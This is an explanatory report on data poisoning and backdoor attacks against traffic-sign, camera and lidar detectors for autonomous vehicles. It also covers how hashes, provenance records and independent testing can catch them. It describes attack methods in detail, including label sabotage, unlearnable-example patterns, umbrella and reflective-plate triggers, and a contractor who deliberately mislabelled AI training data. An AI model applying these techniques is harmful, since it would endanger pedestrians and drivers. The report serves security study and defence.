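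Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes picking the worst one on purpose, to harm the model's training. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues includes a similar case of labellers who sabotaged their work. Both accounts come from anonymous people, and neither includes measurements of the damage. They are still better evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory than any attack on a web dataset, because both describe real work that people deliberately did badly.

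The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating the same kind of material. How much one person can change depends on how the customer divides the work. If several people judge every example, the others can easily outvote one saboteur, but when only one person labels each frame, a bad label stays in the dataset unless a reviewer corrects it.

Labelling nuScenes took 7,937 hours. Someone who did 400 of those hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, would have labelled about 5% of the frames, a hundred times the share of LAION-400M that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. Unlike someone who buys a lapsed domain, the labeller would also have controlled the labels directly.

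### Poison among ordinary mistakes

Public driving data can contain many wrong or missing labels even when no one has tampered with it. In February 2020, Roboflow's founder published an audit of Udacity Dataset 2, which has 15,000 daytime images from Mountain View and nearby cities in California. Thousands of students had used it in a project to build an open-source self-driving car. Sophos' *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists* reports that Roboflow's staff checked every image by hand and found problems in 4,986 of them (33%).

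The missing labels covered thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists. VentureBeat adds that 217 of the images had no labels at all. Searching for unlabeled images would not have been enough to identify these 217, since Roboflow's corrected version still contains 1,720 unlabeled images, presumably because they show nothing that needs a label.

The 33% is the share of images with at least one missing label, so it doesn't mean that a third of the objects lacked labels. The figure covers only this dataset, and other driving datasets may have had more careful labellers. Roboflow sells tools for this kind of work and had an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but it released the corrected labels, so anyone can compare the two versions.

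Nobody has suggested that the gaps in the Udacity data were deliberate, but they show how little checking a popular dataset may receive. If an attacker had removed labels from several hundred pedestrians, the same users would probably have trained on the altered data. Dwyer (2020), in *A popular self-driving car dataset is missing labels for hundreds of pedestrians*, urged developers to check public datasets themselves before relying on them.

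Frequent labelling mistakes also make sabotage harder to detect. A reviewer who finds a pedestrian without a box cannot tell from that image whether the omission was careless or deliberate. Even a pattern of omissions may have an innocent explanation. Labellers who skip small or distant figures to save time will leave out children more often than adults, as an attacker might do on purpose. Statistical screening can detect some unusual patterns, but someone still has to investigate their cause.

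### What hashes, signatures and records prove

The standard defence against tampering is to compare hashes. The publisher runs each file through a method such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash, and publishes the hash. The user then computes the hash of the downloaded copy. If the two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

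Investigators used this method after the LiteLLM attack. According to Hartman, they compared the hashes of every release from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the project's own code archive and found no malicious versions beyond the two already known. They needed a separate copy they could trust because the attackers had published those two versions as if they were normal releases, so a hash calculated from the published file would have matched the download.

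A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone calculated the hash, but not that the file was correct to begin with. If a labeller leaves out a pedestrian before the publisher hashes the dataset, every later download will still pass the check. All 4,986 faulty images in the Udacity data would likewise have matched their hashes.

Web datasets have a similar weakness when publishers add hashes late. A hash must be computed from the picture as it was before any attack, but Carlini and colleagues report that nobody had saved the original image files of LAION-400M. Its hashes can therefore only confirm that a picture matches some later download. If an attacker had replaced the picture before that download, the replacement would pass the check.

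A user must also be sure that the hash is genuine, because an intruder who can replace a dataset on the publisher's server can usually replace the hash printed beside it. With a digital signature, the publisher signs the hash using a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot create a valid signature for an altered file. But signatures fail if the intruder steals the key, and malware like that in LiteLLM was designed to steal credentials. A valid signature also shows only whose key was used to sign the file, so a dishonest supplier can sign corrupted data.

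Carlini and colleagues also propose public logs of dataset contents, modelled on the logs that record website security certificates. These would let every user see which version the others received, so a publisher or an intruder couldn't secretly give one company a poisoned copy and everyone else a clean one.

Provenance records cover the earlier stages that hashes miss, documenting where each recording came from, who labelled it and who changed it afterwards. A developer who discovers that a labeller sabotaged the labels can use the record to find all the frames that person handled and have someone else relabel them. An investigator can also use the record to separate carelessness from intent, for example by showing that all the missing pedestrians come from one person or subcontractor.

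A supplier can sign every step of such a record and still enter false information. If a labeller lends their account to someone else, the record will name the wrong person. Even an accurate record does not show that a pedestrian is missing from the labels. To find that error, someone has to compare the labels with the images, as Roboflow did for all 15,000 Udacity images.

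## How much corruption does it take to make a model useless?

To make an image classifier useless, an attacker usually has to corrupt nearly all of its training data. An attacker who can alter every picture can reduce the model's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing, with changes that people barely notice. Control of only a few percent of the data is enough to lower accuracy by some percentage points or ruin the model's performance on a single class.

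Whether a model is useless depends on its job. A model that guesses at random among the 43 types of sign in GTSRB is right about 2.3% of the time. But a carmaker that needs 99% accuracy would also have to throw away a model that reaches 80%, so an attacker can waste a training run without bringing accuracy anywhere near chance.

### The attacker's problem

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat availability poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the developer responds by training in the usual way. The attacker's problem is

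max over Δ of *L*(*V*, *ŵ*), where *ŵ* is the *w* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ Δ, *w*)

*D* is again the clean training set and Δ the attacker's examples. *L*(*S*, *w*) is the loss of a model with weights *w* on a set of examples *S*. The developer trains on *D* and Δ combined and gets the weights *ŵ*. The attacker wants *L*(*V*, *ŵ*) to be as large as possible, where *V* is a set of clean examples that stands in for the developer's test data.

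Some attackers can alter the developer's pictures instead of adding new ones. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, describe an attacker who adds a small change δᵢ to each training picture *x*ᵢ and leaves its label *y*ᵢ alone:

max over δ of E[ℓ(*f*(*x*; *ŵ*), *y*)], where *ŵ* minimises Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ)

In this version, *f*(*x*; *w*) is the model's prediction for a picture *x*, ℓ is the loss on a single example, and E is the average over clean pictures with their true labels. The attacker can change each colour value in a picture by at most ε, usually 8/255, which is 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

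Both problems are hard because the attacker has to calculate how each change to a poisoned picture would alter *ŵ*, the result of an entire training run.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) studied attacks on a model that separates two classes with a boundary. Only the training examples nearest the boundary determine where it lies, so an attacker can calculate exactly how a new example would move it, and adjust that example step by step to cause more errors. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single added example raised the error rate to between 15% and 20% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images.

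That result came from a very small training set, which Lu and colleagues list as 100 pictures, so one example was 1% of the data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later chapter by the same group, notes that such attacks also threaten systems that keep retraining on data collected during use.

Nobody can do the calculation exactly for a deep neural network, so researchers approximate it. In 2017 one group did this by following a few steps of training, and reported success on 1,000 MNIST pictures. When Lu and colleagues ran that attack on the full MNIST training set, it took 2,153 hours of computing and lowered a network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. They also found that both this attack and the one from 2012 weakened as the training set grew, even when the share of poisoned examples stayed at 3%. The early experiments are therefore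 weak evidence of how these attacks would affect datasets with tens of thousands of pictures.

### Scattered and concentrated label errors

Wrong labels are the simplest form of corruption, and they do little harm when they are scattered at random across many classes. In a hypothetical balanced version of GTSRB, each of the 43 sign types has 900 pictures. If someone replaces 870 of the stop-sign labels with other labels chosen at random, 30 pictures keep the right label, while each of the 42 wrong labels appears on only about 21. "Stop" is still the most common label on pictures of stop signs, so a model that learns the most common label will classify them correctly.

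If α is the share of wrong labels, the true label keeps its lead as long as 1 − α is greater than α/42. It loses the lead only when α reaches 42/43, or 97.7%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain neural networks can tolerate random label errors right up to this limit. Let *p* be the probability that a picture shows a particular type of sign, and *q* the probability that its label names that type after someone has scattered the errors. For 43 classes,

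*q* = α/42 + (1 − 43α/42) × *p*

Below the limit, the bracket is positive, so the type with the highest *p* also has the highest *q*. A network that estimates *q* accurately chooses the right sign without any information about which labels are wrong. With *K* classes, the limit is (*K* − 1)/*K*.

The proof assumes an unlimited supply of training data. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested real datasets. They kept a fixed number of correctly labelled pictures and added increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a network still recognised 91% of the MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training pictures in ten classes, the best network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

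Those networks still had plenty of correct labels to learn from. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. If someone treated every class in the imaginary sign dataset like the stop signs, only 1,290 correct labels would remain, and a real network would probably do badly. Even so, an attacker who could only introduce random errors would have to corrupt most of the dataset.

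An attacker who concentrates the errors needs far fewer. Suppose someone relabels 451 of the 900 stop signs as one particular speed limit. Most pictures of stop signs now have the same wrong label, so the model learns to classify stop signs as that speed limit. The attacker has changed 1.2% of the dataset and may have ruined its most important class. The other 42 classes still work, so accuracy on a balanced test set falls by at most 2.3 points.

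Priebe and colleagues relabeled some examples in each class as one other class, and found that networks tolerated the errors until about half the labels were wrong. Damage to less than half of a class may therefore do little. In a 2026 study of lidar point clouds, a classifier still worked after the researchers had damaged 40% of one class.

Rare classes take fewer false labels to ruin. A sign type with 200 pictures would need only 101. Cinà and colleagues mention a real attempt to corrupt Google's image search, in which extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers". Presumably few genuine pictures had that tag, so a small number of false ones could dominate the results.

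A single dishonest labeller would find it harder to reach half of a class. In nuScenes, one person could have labelled 5% of the data in ten weeks. The same share of the sign pictures would be 1,935, enough to take over four classes. But if the labelling firm distributed the pictures at random, the labeller would see only about 45 of the 900 stop signs. They could take over a class only if they could choose their pictures, or if the firm gave each person particular types of sign.

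Lu and colleagues confirmed that false labels are a poor way to ruin a whole network. When they added mislabelled pictures equal to 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy fell by 0.16 points. On MNIST, they added as many mislabelled pictures as there were clean ones, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points or less. Each digit was always given the same false label, so the MNIST test was right at the one-half limit, beyond which false labels would outnumber true ones. A few more false labels might therefore have changed the result.

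### A faint pattern on every picture

Altering the pictures can do much more damage than altering the labels, if the attacker can alter every picture. Suppose someone gives every stop-sign picture a faint green tint in one corner and every speed-limit picture a faint blue one. The tint predicts the label perfectly, and a network can detect it more easily than a sign's shape and lettering. Training reinforces whatever lowers the loss, so the network learns the tint. Once the loss is close to zero, further training changes little, and the network learns hardly anything about the signs. Signs on the road have no tint, so the network misreads them.

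Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, tried a version almost as simple as the tinted corners, which did not require solving the two-level problem. They divided each CIFAR-10 picture into quarters and slightly shifted the colours of each quarter, using one random combination per class. After training on these pictures, a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, classified 11.45% of clean pictures correctly, where guessing gives 10%.

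Huang and colleagues introduced the best-known attack of this kind, "unlearnable examples", in 2021 to protect people who don't want companies to train on their photographs. Their program alternates between training a model and changing the pictures to lower the model's loss further. The developer's training program then has almost no errors to learn from. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 by Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 reached 94.56% accuracy after training on clean pictures and 19.85% after training on unlearnable ones. Random noise of the same strength lowered its accuracy only to 90.52%, so the damage comes from the pattern of the changes, not their size.

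Fowl and colleagues did even more damage by changing the pictures in the opposite direction. They altered each picture to maximize the loss of a model already trained on clean data. Because that model stays fixed, the attacker solves one optimization problem instead of two nested ones. A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures reached 6.25% accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

A model can do worse than guessing only if it has learned something consistently wrong. When an attacker alters a picture of a dog until a fixed model classifies it as a cat, the picture gains faint features that networks associate with cats, but it is still labeled "dog". A network trained on many such pictures learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", and then classifies real cats as dogs.

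Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers pushed each class towards one particular other class, the new network confused exactly those pairs. When they replaced the altered pictures' original labels with the fixed model's labels, accuracy on clean pictures rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the altered pictures still contained useful information, but their original labels didn't match it.

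The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. Pushing each class towards one other class lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 3.57%, even though no colour value changed by more than 4/255. A large dataset therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can alter all of it.

### The attack on traffic signs

In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) applied the unlearnable-examples method to GTSRB and a smaller Chinese collection with 58 types of sign. They used one pattern for each type of sign and tested three limits on how much a colour value could change. At 4/255 the patterns were barely visible, and at 16/255 people could just see them. The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 on the altered pictures and measured its accuracy on clean ones.

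| Dataset | Limit on change | Accuracy after clean training | After training on poisoned data | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 4/255 | 99.90% | 52.10% | 99.86% |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 99.90% | 22.38% | 99.59% |
| GTSRB | 16/255 | 99.90% | 10.6% | 96.05% |
| Chinese signs | 4/255 | 98.56% | 70.26% | 98.32% |
| Chinese signs | 8/255 | 98.56% | 45.44% | 98.32% |
| Chinese signs | 16/255 | 98.56% | 25.18% | 98.08% |

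Even the weakest of these attacks made the sign reader unfit for use in a car. However, the researchers gave the attacker an advantage by designing and testing the patterns on the same type of network.

To repair the damage, they changed the poisoned pictures before training. Turning a picture grey replaces each pixel's three colour values with one, which destroys most of a colour pattern but leaves the sign readable. This was enough for the two weaker attacks on GTSRB. For the strongest, they also varied brightness and hue and inverted the colours. After each change they retrained the network, tested it on clean pictures, and added another change if accuracy was still too low.

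The repair takes little effort, but it doesn't fully restore accuracy. At 96.05% accuracy, the repaired network misread about 310 of the 7,842 test pictures, compared with about eight after clean training. The developer also needs clean pictures to check whether the accuracy has recovered.

Hapuarachchi and colleagues also built a small network that classified individual pictures as clean or poisoned with more than 99% accuracy. They trained it on examples of the same attack, so it might not recognise a different pattern.

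### When the developer trains differently

Attackers usually design a pattern for one way of training, and many patterns lose much of their effect if the developer uses another. The easiest change is to stop after fewer passes through the training data, called epochs. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recreated the attack by Fowl and colleagues, accuracy on clean pictures reached 57.3% around the eighth epoch but had fallen to 8.15% after 100.

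Early stopping helps less against patterns that a network learns quickly. With the coloured quarters, accuracy never rose above 24.51% during training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found the same tendency across 25 poisons. The developer again needs clean pictures to choose when to stop, because pictures held out from a poisoned dataset contain the same shortcut. No carmaker could use a sign reader with 57% accuracy, so stopping early would not produce a usable model.

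The developer can also use contrastive learning, in which a network first learns without labels. It learns to represent two altered versions of the same picture alike and other pictures differently. A short second stage then uses the labels. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) trained models on unlearnable CIFAR-10 pictures. Ordinary training gave 18.47% accuracy, but each of five contrastive methods gave about 89%.

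An attacker can prepare for this. Liu, Backes and Zhang designed a pattern by alternating between ordinary and contrastive training, and none of the six methods reached more than 41.72% accuracy against it. On two harder datasets with more classes, none reached 10%. The pattern is weaker against ordinary training than the best specialised patterns, but an attacker may accept that because it works without knowing how the developer will train.

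Adversarial training is a more general defence. While the network trains, the program keeps altering the pictures in whatever way raises the loss most, so that the network stops relying on faint patterns. Fowl and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on their poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures to 83.01%. Blurring the pictures raised it only to 11.94%, so simple changes like those in the traffic-sign study don't defeat every attack. But adversarial training takes much more computing and reduces accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite an ImageNet result in which it lowered a larger network's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%.

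### When some of the data is clean

A small amount of clean data defeats most of the attacks on pictures described so far. When Hapuarachchi and colleagues poisoned 95% of the GTSRB training pictures instead of all of them, leaving about 1,570 clean, accuracy rose from about 10% to more than 90%. A network that relies on the shortcut gets the clean pictures wrong, so the loss stays high until the network learns to recognise the signs.

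Poisoned pictures in a mixed dataset mostly don't harm the model, but they don't help it either. Fowl and colleagues compared networks trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures with networks trained on the clean part alone. With 20% of CIFAR-10 left clean, the mixture gave 88.23% accuracy and the clean part alone gave 87.90%. With half of it clean, the figures were 92.20% and 92.48%. A developer who unknowingly buys such data gets a model about as good as the clean pictures alone can produce, and loses roughly the accuracy that the other pictures would have added had they been clean.

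A newer attack works better when the attacker controls only part of the training data. Yu and Sakuma (2025) argue in *Beyond Full Poisoning* that earlier methods fail because they try to raise the loss on clean pictures, while the developer's training keeps lowering it on the clean pictures in the mixture. In their method, the attacker first trains a deliberately bad model, using false labels on the pictures under the attacker's control. The attacker then restores the true labels and alters those pictures so that ordinary training on the mixture leads to nearly the same weights as the bad model. This requires only pictures similar to the developer's clean ones.

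The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when different shares of the whole training set are poisoned. A network trained only on clean data reached 94.1%.

| Attack | 40% poisoned | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable examples | 91.9% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 19.2% |
| Fowl and colleagues | 91.9% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| Yu and Sakuma | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 19.4% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 80% corruption caused an even larger drop in accuracy, from 77.4% to 36.4%. These results weaken the claim that an attacker must control nearly all the data, since a model with 72% accuracy would also be unusable in a car.

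The new attack still needs larger changes to the pictures than usual, up to 25/255, or about a tenth of the full colour range. With the usual maximum of 8/255, accuracy stayed at 90.9% even when 80% of the pictures were poisoned. The attack also needs a large share of poisoned pictures. With 20% poisoned, the larger changes lowered accuracy only to 88.4%.

Yu and Sakuma also found a reliable way to detect their own attack. A developer who buys data from several suppliers can train a separate model on each supplier's pictures and test them all on clean data. The model trained only on poisoned pictures does very badly, which identified the poisoned source every time in their experiments. This method requires extra training runs, and it doesn't help a developer who has only one supplier and no trustworthy test pictures.

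Most of the older attacks fail if the developer adds a modest number of pictures from its own cars, even when the seller has poisoned every picture in the dataset. An outsider who rents lapsed web domains controls far too little of a dataset to make a model useless with any of these methods.

### Attackers who can only add pictures

Many attackers cannot change a developer's existing data but can add new pictures to it. Lu and colleagues studied this case because they considered it more realistic. They built a network that generates thousands of poisoned pictures together, and trained it by alternating between updates to the network and updates to a copy of the developer's model. The pictures looked normal and had correct labels. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 training set by 3% with these pictures lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%. Preparing the pictures took 162 hours on eight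 graphics processors.

The same group found a stronger method a year later. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, first damaged a trained model's weights directly, without any poisoned data, and made the damaged weights the target. They then looked for pictures that would make ordinary training settle on those weights. Training stops changing the weights when the average gradient of the loss is zero, so the poisoned pictures have to cancel the gradient of the clean ones:

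*g*(*D*) + *r* × *g*(Δ) = 0

Here *g* is the average gradient at the target weights, and *r* is the ratio of poisoned to clean images. The table shows how many points of accuracy a ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10.

| Pictures added, relative to the clean set | Share of the combined set | 2022 attack | 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 6.28 | 16.40 |
| 100% | 50% | 17.21 | 18.33 |

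The 2023 method more than doubled the damage from a small number of poisoned pictures, which suggests that earlier experiments understated what such an attacker can do. But the damage grows slowly after that. Adding 33 times as many poisoned pictures lowered the model's accuracy by less than five further points, and it was still right more than three quarters of the time.

Lu and colleagues showed that part of this limit is mathematical. Clean data pulls the weights away from the target during training, and each poisoned example can pull back only so hard. For logistic regression, a simple method for separating two classes, the attacker can reach the target only if *r* is at least

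τ = max(⟨*w*, *g*(*D*)⟩ / 0.28, 0)

where *w* stands for the target weights and ⟨*w*, *g*(*D*)⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The figure 0.28 is the strongest opposing pull that one poisoned example can exert. For neural networks the formula gives only an estimate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment it came to 1.29, or more poisoned pictures than clean ones. With that many, the model lost 19.98 points, close to the 21.69 points that the researchers had achieved by damaging the weights directly.

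Least-squares regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class, has no such threshold. An attacker can shift the fitted model by any amount with a single example, if its values are extreme enough. Object detectors also predict numbers, such as the positions of boxes, but this result covers only simple linear models and assumes that values in the data can be arbitrarily large.

Pixel values in real pictures fall within a limited range, and enforcing that range weakens the 2023 attack on classifiers. On MNIST, adding 3% poisoned pictures lowered a network's accuracy by 9.55 points. When Lu and colleagues kept the poisoned pictures' pixel values within the range found in the clean pictures, accuracy dropped by only 5.87 points. A defence that removes examples with unusual gradients reduced the drop further, to 4.36 points.

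The attacker in these experiments also knows a great deal, including the developer's clean training data and type of network. When Lu and colleagues prepared poison in 2022 using a simple model instead of the actual network, the network's accuracy on MNIST fell by 0.27 points instead of 1.11. A supplier or an insider might know this much, but someone who uploads pictures and hopes a developer will collect them usually would not.

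An attacker would not easily get enough pictures into the dataset. Adding 3% to the GTSRB training set would take about 1,180 pictures. In LAION-400M, $60 could buy 0.01% of the dataset, but the same share of GTSRB would be about four pictures.

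## Would testing reveal the damage before the model drives a vehicle?

A test will usually reveal a useless model if the test data comes from a different source than the training data. If both come from the same corrupted dataset, even a useless model can get a good score. Backdoors are harder to catch, because the model behaves almost normally until the trigger appears in its input. Researchers have planted backdoors in several camera and lidar detectors, but attacks that change only the training data work on some detectors and fail on others.

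### The argument for trusting the test

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early version of the sceptics' argument. They described an experiment in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a model misclassify one class 99% of the time. They thought such an attack would rarely do harm in practice, because the developer would test the model, see how badly it performed and reject it.

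The developer in their account follows a simple rule and accepts a model only if

acc(*V*) ≥ *a*

where acc(*V*) is the model's accuracy on a validation set *V*, and *a* is the lowest accuracy the developer will tolerate. The developer might choose *a* from experience with similar tasks, from the accuracy of a simpler model trained in-house, or from a contract with a supplier.

This rule easily catches the worst cases of availability poisoning, such as the traffic-sign reader that Hapuarachchi and colleagues ruined. Smaller losses, such as the few points of accuracy that Lu and colleagues removed by adding pictures, are harder to recognise. A developer who had never trained a model on clean data of the same kind might conclude that the task was difficult.

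An average can also hide the loss of a whole class. In nuScenes, mean average precision (mAP) is averaged over ten classes, so if the average precision for pedestrians drops from 50% to zero, mAP falls by only five percentage points. The developer has to check each class separately to see that the detector no longer finds pedestrians.

### When the test data has the same fault

The sceptics' argument fails if the developer takes the test set from the same corrupted dataset. Suppose a developer buys recordings in which the labellers, carelessly or on purpose, drew no boxes around pedestrians at dusk. The developer holds out some recordings for testing. These show 1,000 pedestrians in daylight, all with boxes, and 200 at dusk, none with boxes.

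A detector trained on the other recordings learns to ignore people at dusk but finds 900 of the daylight pedestrians. Measured against the supplier's labels, its recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. On an independent, correctly labelled test set with the same mix of pedestrians, its recall is 900 out of 1,200, or 75%, and its recall at dusk is zero.

Suppose the developer also has a detector trained on correct labels, which finds 90% of pedestrians at any time of day. On the held-out recordings it draws 1,080 boxes, each around a real person. But 180 of those people have no box in the supplier's labels, so the test counts their boxes as false alarms. The table compares the two detectors, assuming that neither draws a box where there is nobody.

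| Detector | Held-out recall | Held-out precision | Independent recall | Independent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the faulty labels | 90% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Trained on correct labels | 90% | 83% | 90% | 100% |

A developer who relied on the held-out scores would choose the detector that misses everyone at dusk.

Even a useless model can pass a test that uses pictures from the same poisoned dataset. If Hapuarachchi and colleagues had tested their ruined sign reader on held-out pictures with the same faint patterns as the training pictures, it would probably have classified nearly all of them correctly.

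Developers can avoid this problem by recording test drives with their own cars and asking people who don't work for the supplier to label them. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* similarly recommends checking models periodically against trusted datasets. A small test set can expose a fault like the one in the example. Ten independent examples of pedestrians at dusk would be enough, because a detector that normally finds 90% of pedestrians would miss all ten by chance only about once in ten billion attempts.

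However, the test drives must include the conditions in which the detector fails. If the developer's cars drove only in daylight, both detectors would find 90% of pedestrians. The developer must also look at the results for dusk separately. If only 2% of the pedestrians in the test set appear at dusk, a detector that misses all of them but finds 90% of the others still has an overall recall of 88.2%.

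### Why a backdoor can pass an independent test

A backdoor can go unnoticed even in a large, correctly labelled test set from an independent source. If the trigger appears by chance in one image per million, the probability that none of *n* test images contains it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

If the trigger appears in one in a million images, a test on 100,000 images misses it about 90% of the time. The developer would need about three million images for a 95% chance of including it at least once. At the two labelled frames per second used in nuScenes, 100,000 images cover about 14 hours of driving and three million cover about 417 hours. The real chance of missing the trigger is higher than calculated here, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and don't count as separate chances.

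The developer might overlook the fault even if the trigger appeared. One extra error in 100,000 images lowers accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. A model with 99% accuracy would make about 1,000 other mistakes on the same images, and someone would have to notice that this one had an unusual cause.

Researchers measure a backdoor by the model's accuracy on ordinary data and by the attack success rate, which is how often the model makes the intended mistake when the trigger is present (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, 2025). A developer can measure the accuracy but not the attack success rate, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

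The attacker has to compromise when choosing a trigger. A specially printed sticker will almost never appear in the developer's test data, but someone has to put it on a sign or a car to cause the fault. A common object doesn't have to be planted, but it can also cause mistakes during testing.

### Backdoors in camera models

The example of the yellow sticker on a stop sign comes from Gu and colleagues. When a picture contained a trigger of this kind, their model classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. It also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it, although one photograph is very little evidence of how it would perform on the road.

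In this study, the attacker is a company that trains the model for a customer. It can change the training procedure and even set the weights by hand. But the researchers created their backdoors mainly by adding poisoned pictures to the training data, so an attacker who controls only the data might also succeed.

A trigger on the road looks larger or smaller depending on its distance, and it can appear anywhere in the picture. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could work under these conditions, using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Attacks using the method from "BadNets" succeeded 94% of the time when the trigger was in the same corner as during training. When the researchers moved it around the picture, the average success rate dropped to 21%.

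Pasting photographs of a mug, taken from several angles, into training pictures at different sizes and positions raised the average success rate across positions to 91%. The figure covers six kinds of attack, including making objects disappear and making the detector report objects that weren't there. The ordinary score fell by two points on average, but by almost eight in one attack, a drop that a careful developer might notice.

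Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has complete control over the detector's training and supplies it ready-trained. They poisoned 30% or 70% of the training pictures, depending on the attack, and inserted the mug digitally instead of testing the detector on real scenes containing one. Their results are therefore more relevant to developers who download ready-trained models than to those who buy recordings.

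*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker much less control. The attacker works for a labelling company and can change labels but not the pictures or the training. The trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead, which already occurs in COCO. The researchers changed labels in 1,779 of the 118,287 training pictures (1.5%), either removing the box around the person or relabelling the person as a stop sign.

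Researchers trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and tested them on nine phone videos of real people with umbrellas. In six videos with varied lighting, distance and viewing angle, the attacks succeeded in about 99% of frames on average. In three videos where people moved the umbrella around, the average was between 95% and 98%. The attack was reliable only when it affected at least 0.9% of the training pictures, or about 1,065.

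This backdoor passed the ordinary test even though its trigger is fairly common. About 75 of COCO's 5,000 validation pictures contain the trigger, if people with umbrellas appear as often there as in the training pictures. Yet mAP fell by at most 0.9 points, because the score covers 80 object classes and most people in the pictures have no umbrella.

A tester who checked the detector separately on people with umbrellas would find the fault at once, but would first have to think of umbrellas among countless other possibilities. The backdoor also caused some mistakes when the umbrella was not in the trigger position, which could give a developer a clue. The average rate of these mistakes was below 4% for each attack and detector, but it reached 11% in one video, mostly when the umbrella was close to the trigger position.

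### Backdoors in lidar models

A sticker that stands out in a photograph may hardly affect a lidar, which measures distance and the strength of the reflected laser light. In *MOBA* (2025), Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues instead chose an object for its reflection, a small reflective plate that they disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign and fixed to a car's rear window. Their attacker poisons a public dataset by changing its lidar scans and labels, but doesn't control the training or know the type of detector.

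The researchers trained detectors on KITTI with simulated signs in 15% of the data, then tested them on about 500 scans of a real car with a real sign. The attack succeeded 90% to 94% of the time against three lidar detectors and 96% of the time against a detector that combines lidar with a camera, so adding a camera didn't protect the system. The lidar detectors' mAP on ordinary data stayed at about 90%.

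In the main experiment, the attack was meant to shrink the box around the car, and these percentages measure how much the box shrank, not the share of cars that disappeared. In a separate experiment, the attack was meant to make the detector miss the car completely. One lidar detector missed 95% of the cars with the sign, while the camera-and-lidar detector missed 58%.

The attack succeeded less often when the researchers poisoned less of the data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, which would be about 186 of KITTI's 3,712 training scans, the success rate was 70% on one lidar detector and 65% on the combined detector.

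The researchers also tested similar signs made of paper, which had success rates of 46% to 51%. They took this as evidence that the reflective material mattered, but it also suggests that an ordinary paper sign could set off the backdoor to some extent. If so, the fault might appear in normal traffic, and a developer who tested in enough traffic would have a better chance of seeing it.

In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) studied an attacker who cannot change labels. The attacker leaves an unusual object on or near parked cars, where a data-collection vehicle will scan it. Labellers correctly mark the cars, and the detector learns to associate the object's reflections with cars. When someone later places the same object near a pedestrian or cyclist, the detector may report a car instead. An attacker could in principle do this without access to the supplier's computers or staff.

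Parsons and Li simulated the attack by adding points to existing KITTI scans. They poisoned 16 of 3,260 training scans (0.5%), and the PointPillars detector then classified 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists as cars when the trigger was present. The average was 73%, compared with 42% when they placed the trigger's points at random.

The random trigger hid people at least as well, since the detector found none of the pedestrians or cyclists when that trigger was present. Both triggers put about 1,000 extra points around a person, which might confuse a detector even without poisoned training. The random-trigger detector had also trained on poisoned scans, so the comparison doesn't show how a clean detector would react.

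The attack was weaker on another detector, SECOND. The researchers poisoned 10% of its training scans and used looser criteria for success, but the detector reported only 47.5% of pedestrians and cyclists as cars. The random trigger did better, at 56.5%. When the researchers counted only cars reported with at least 50% confidence, the rate was 25.5% for their own trigger and 8% for the random one.

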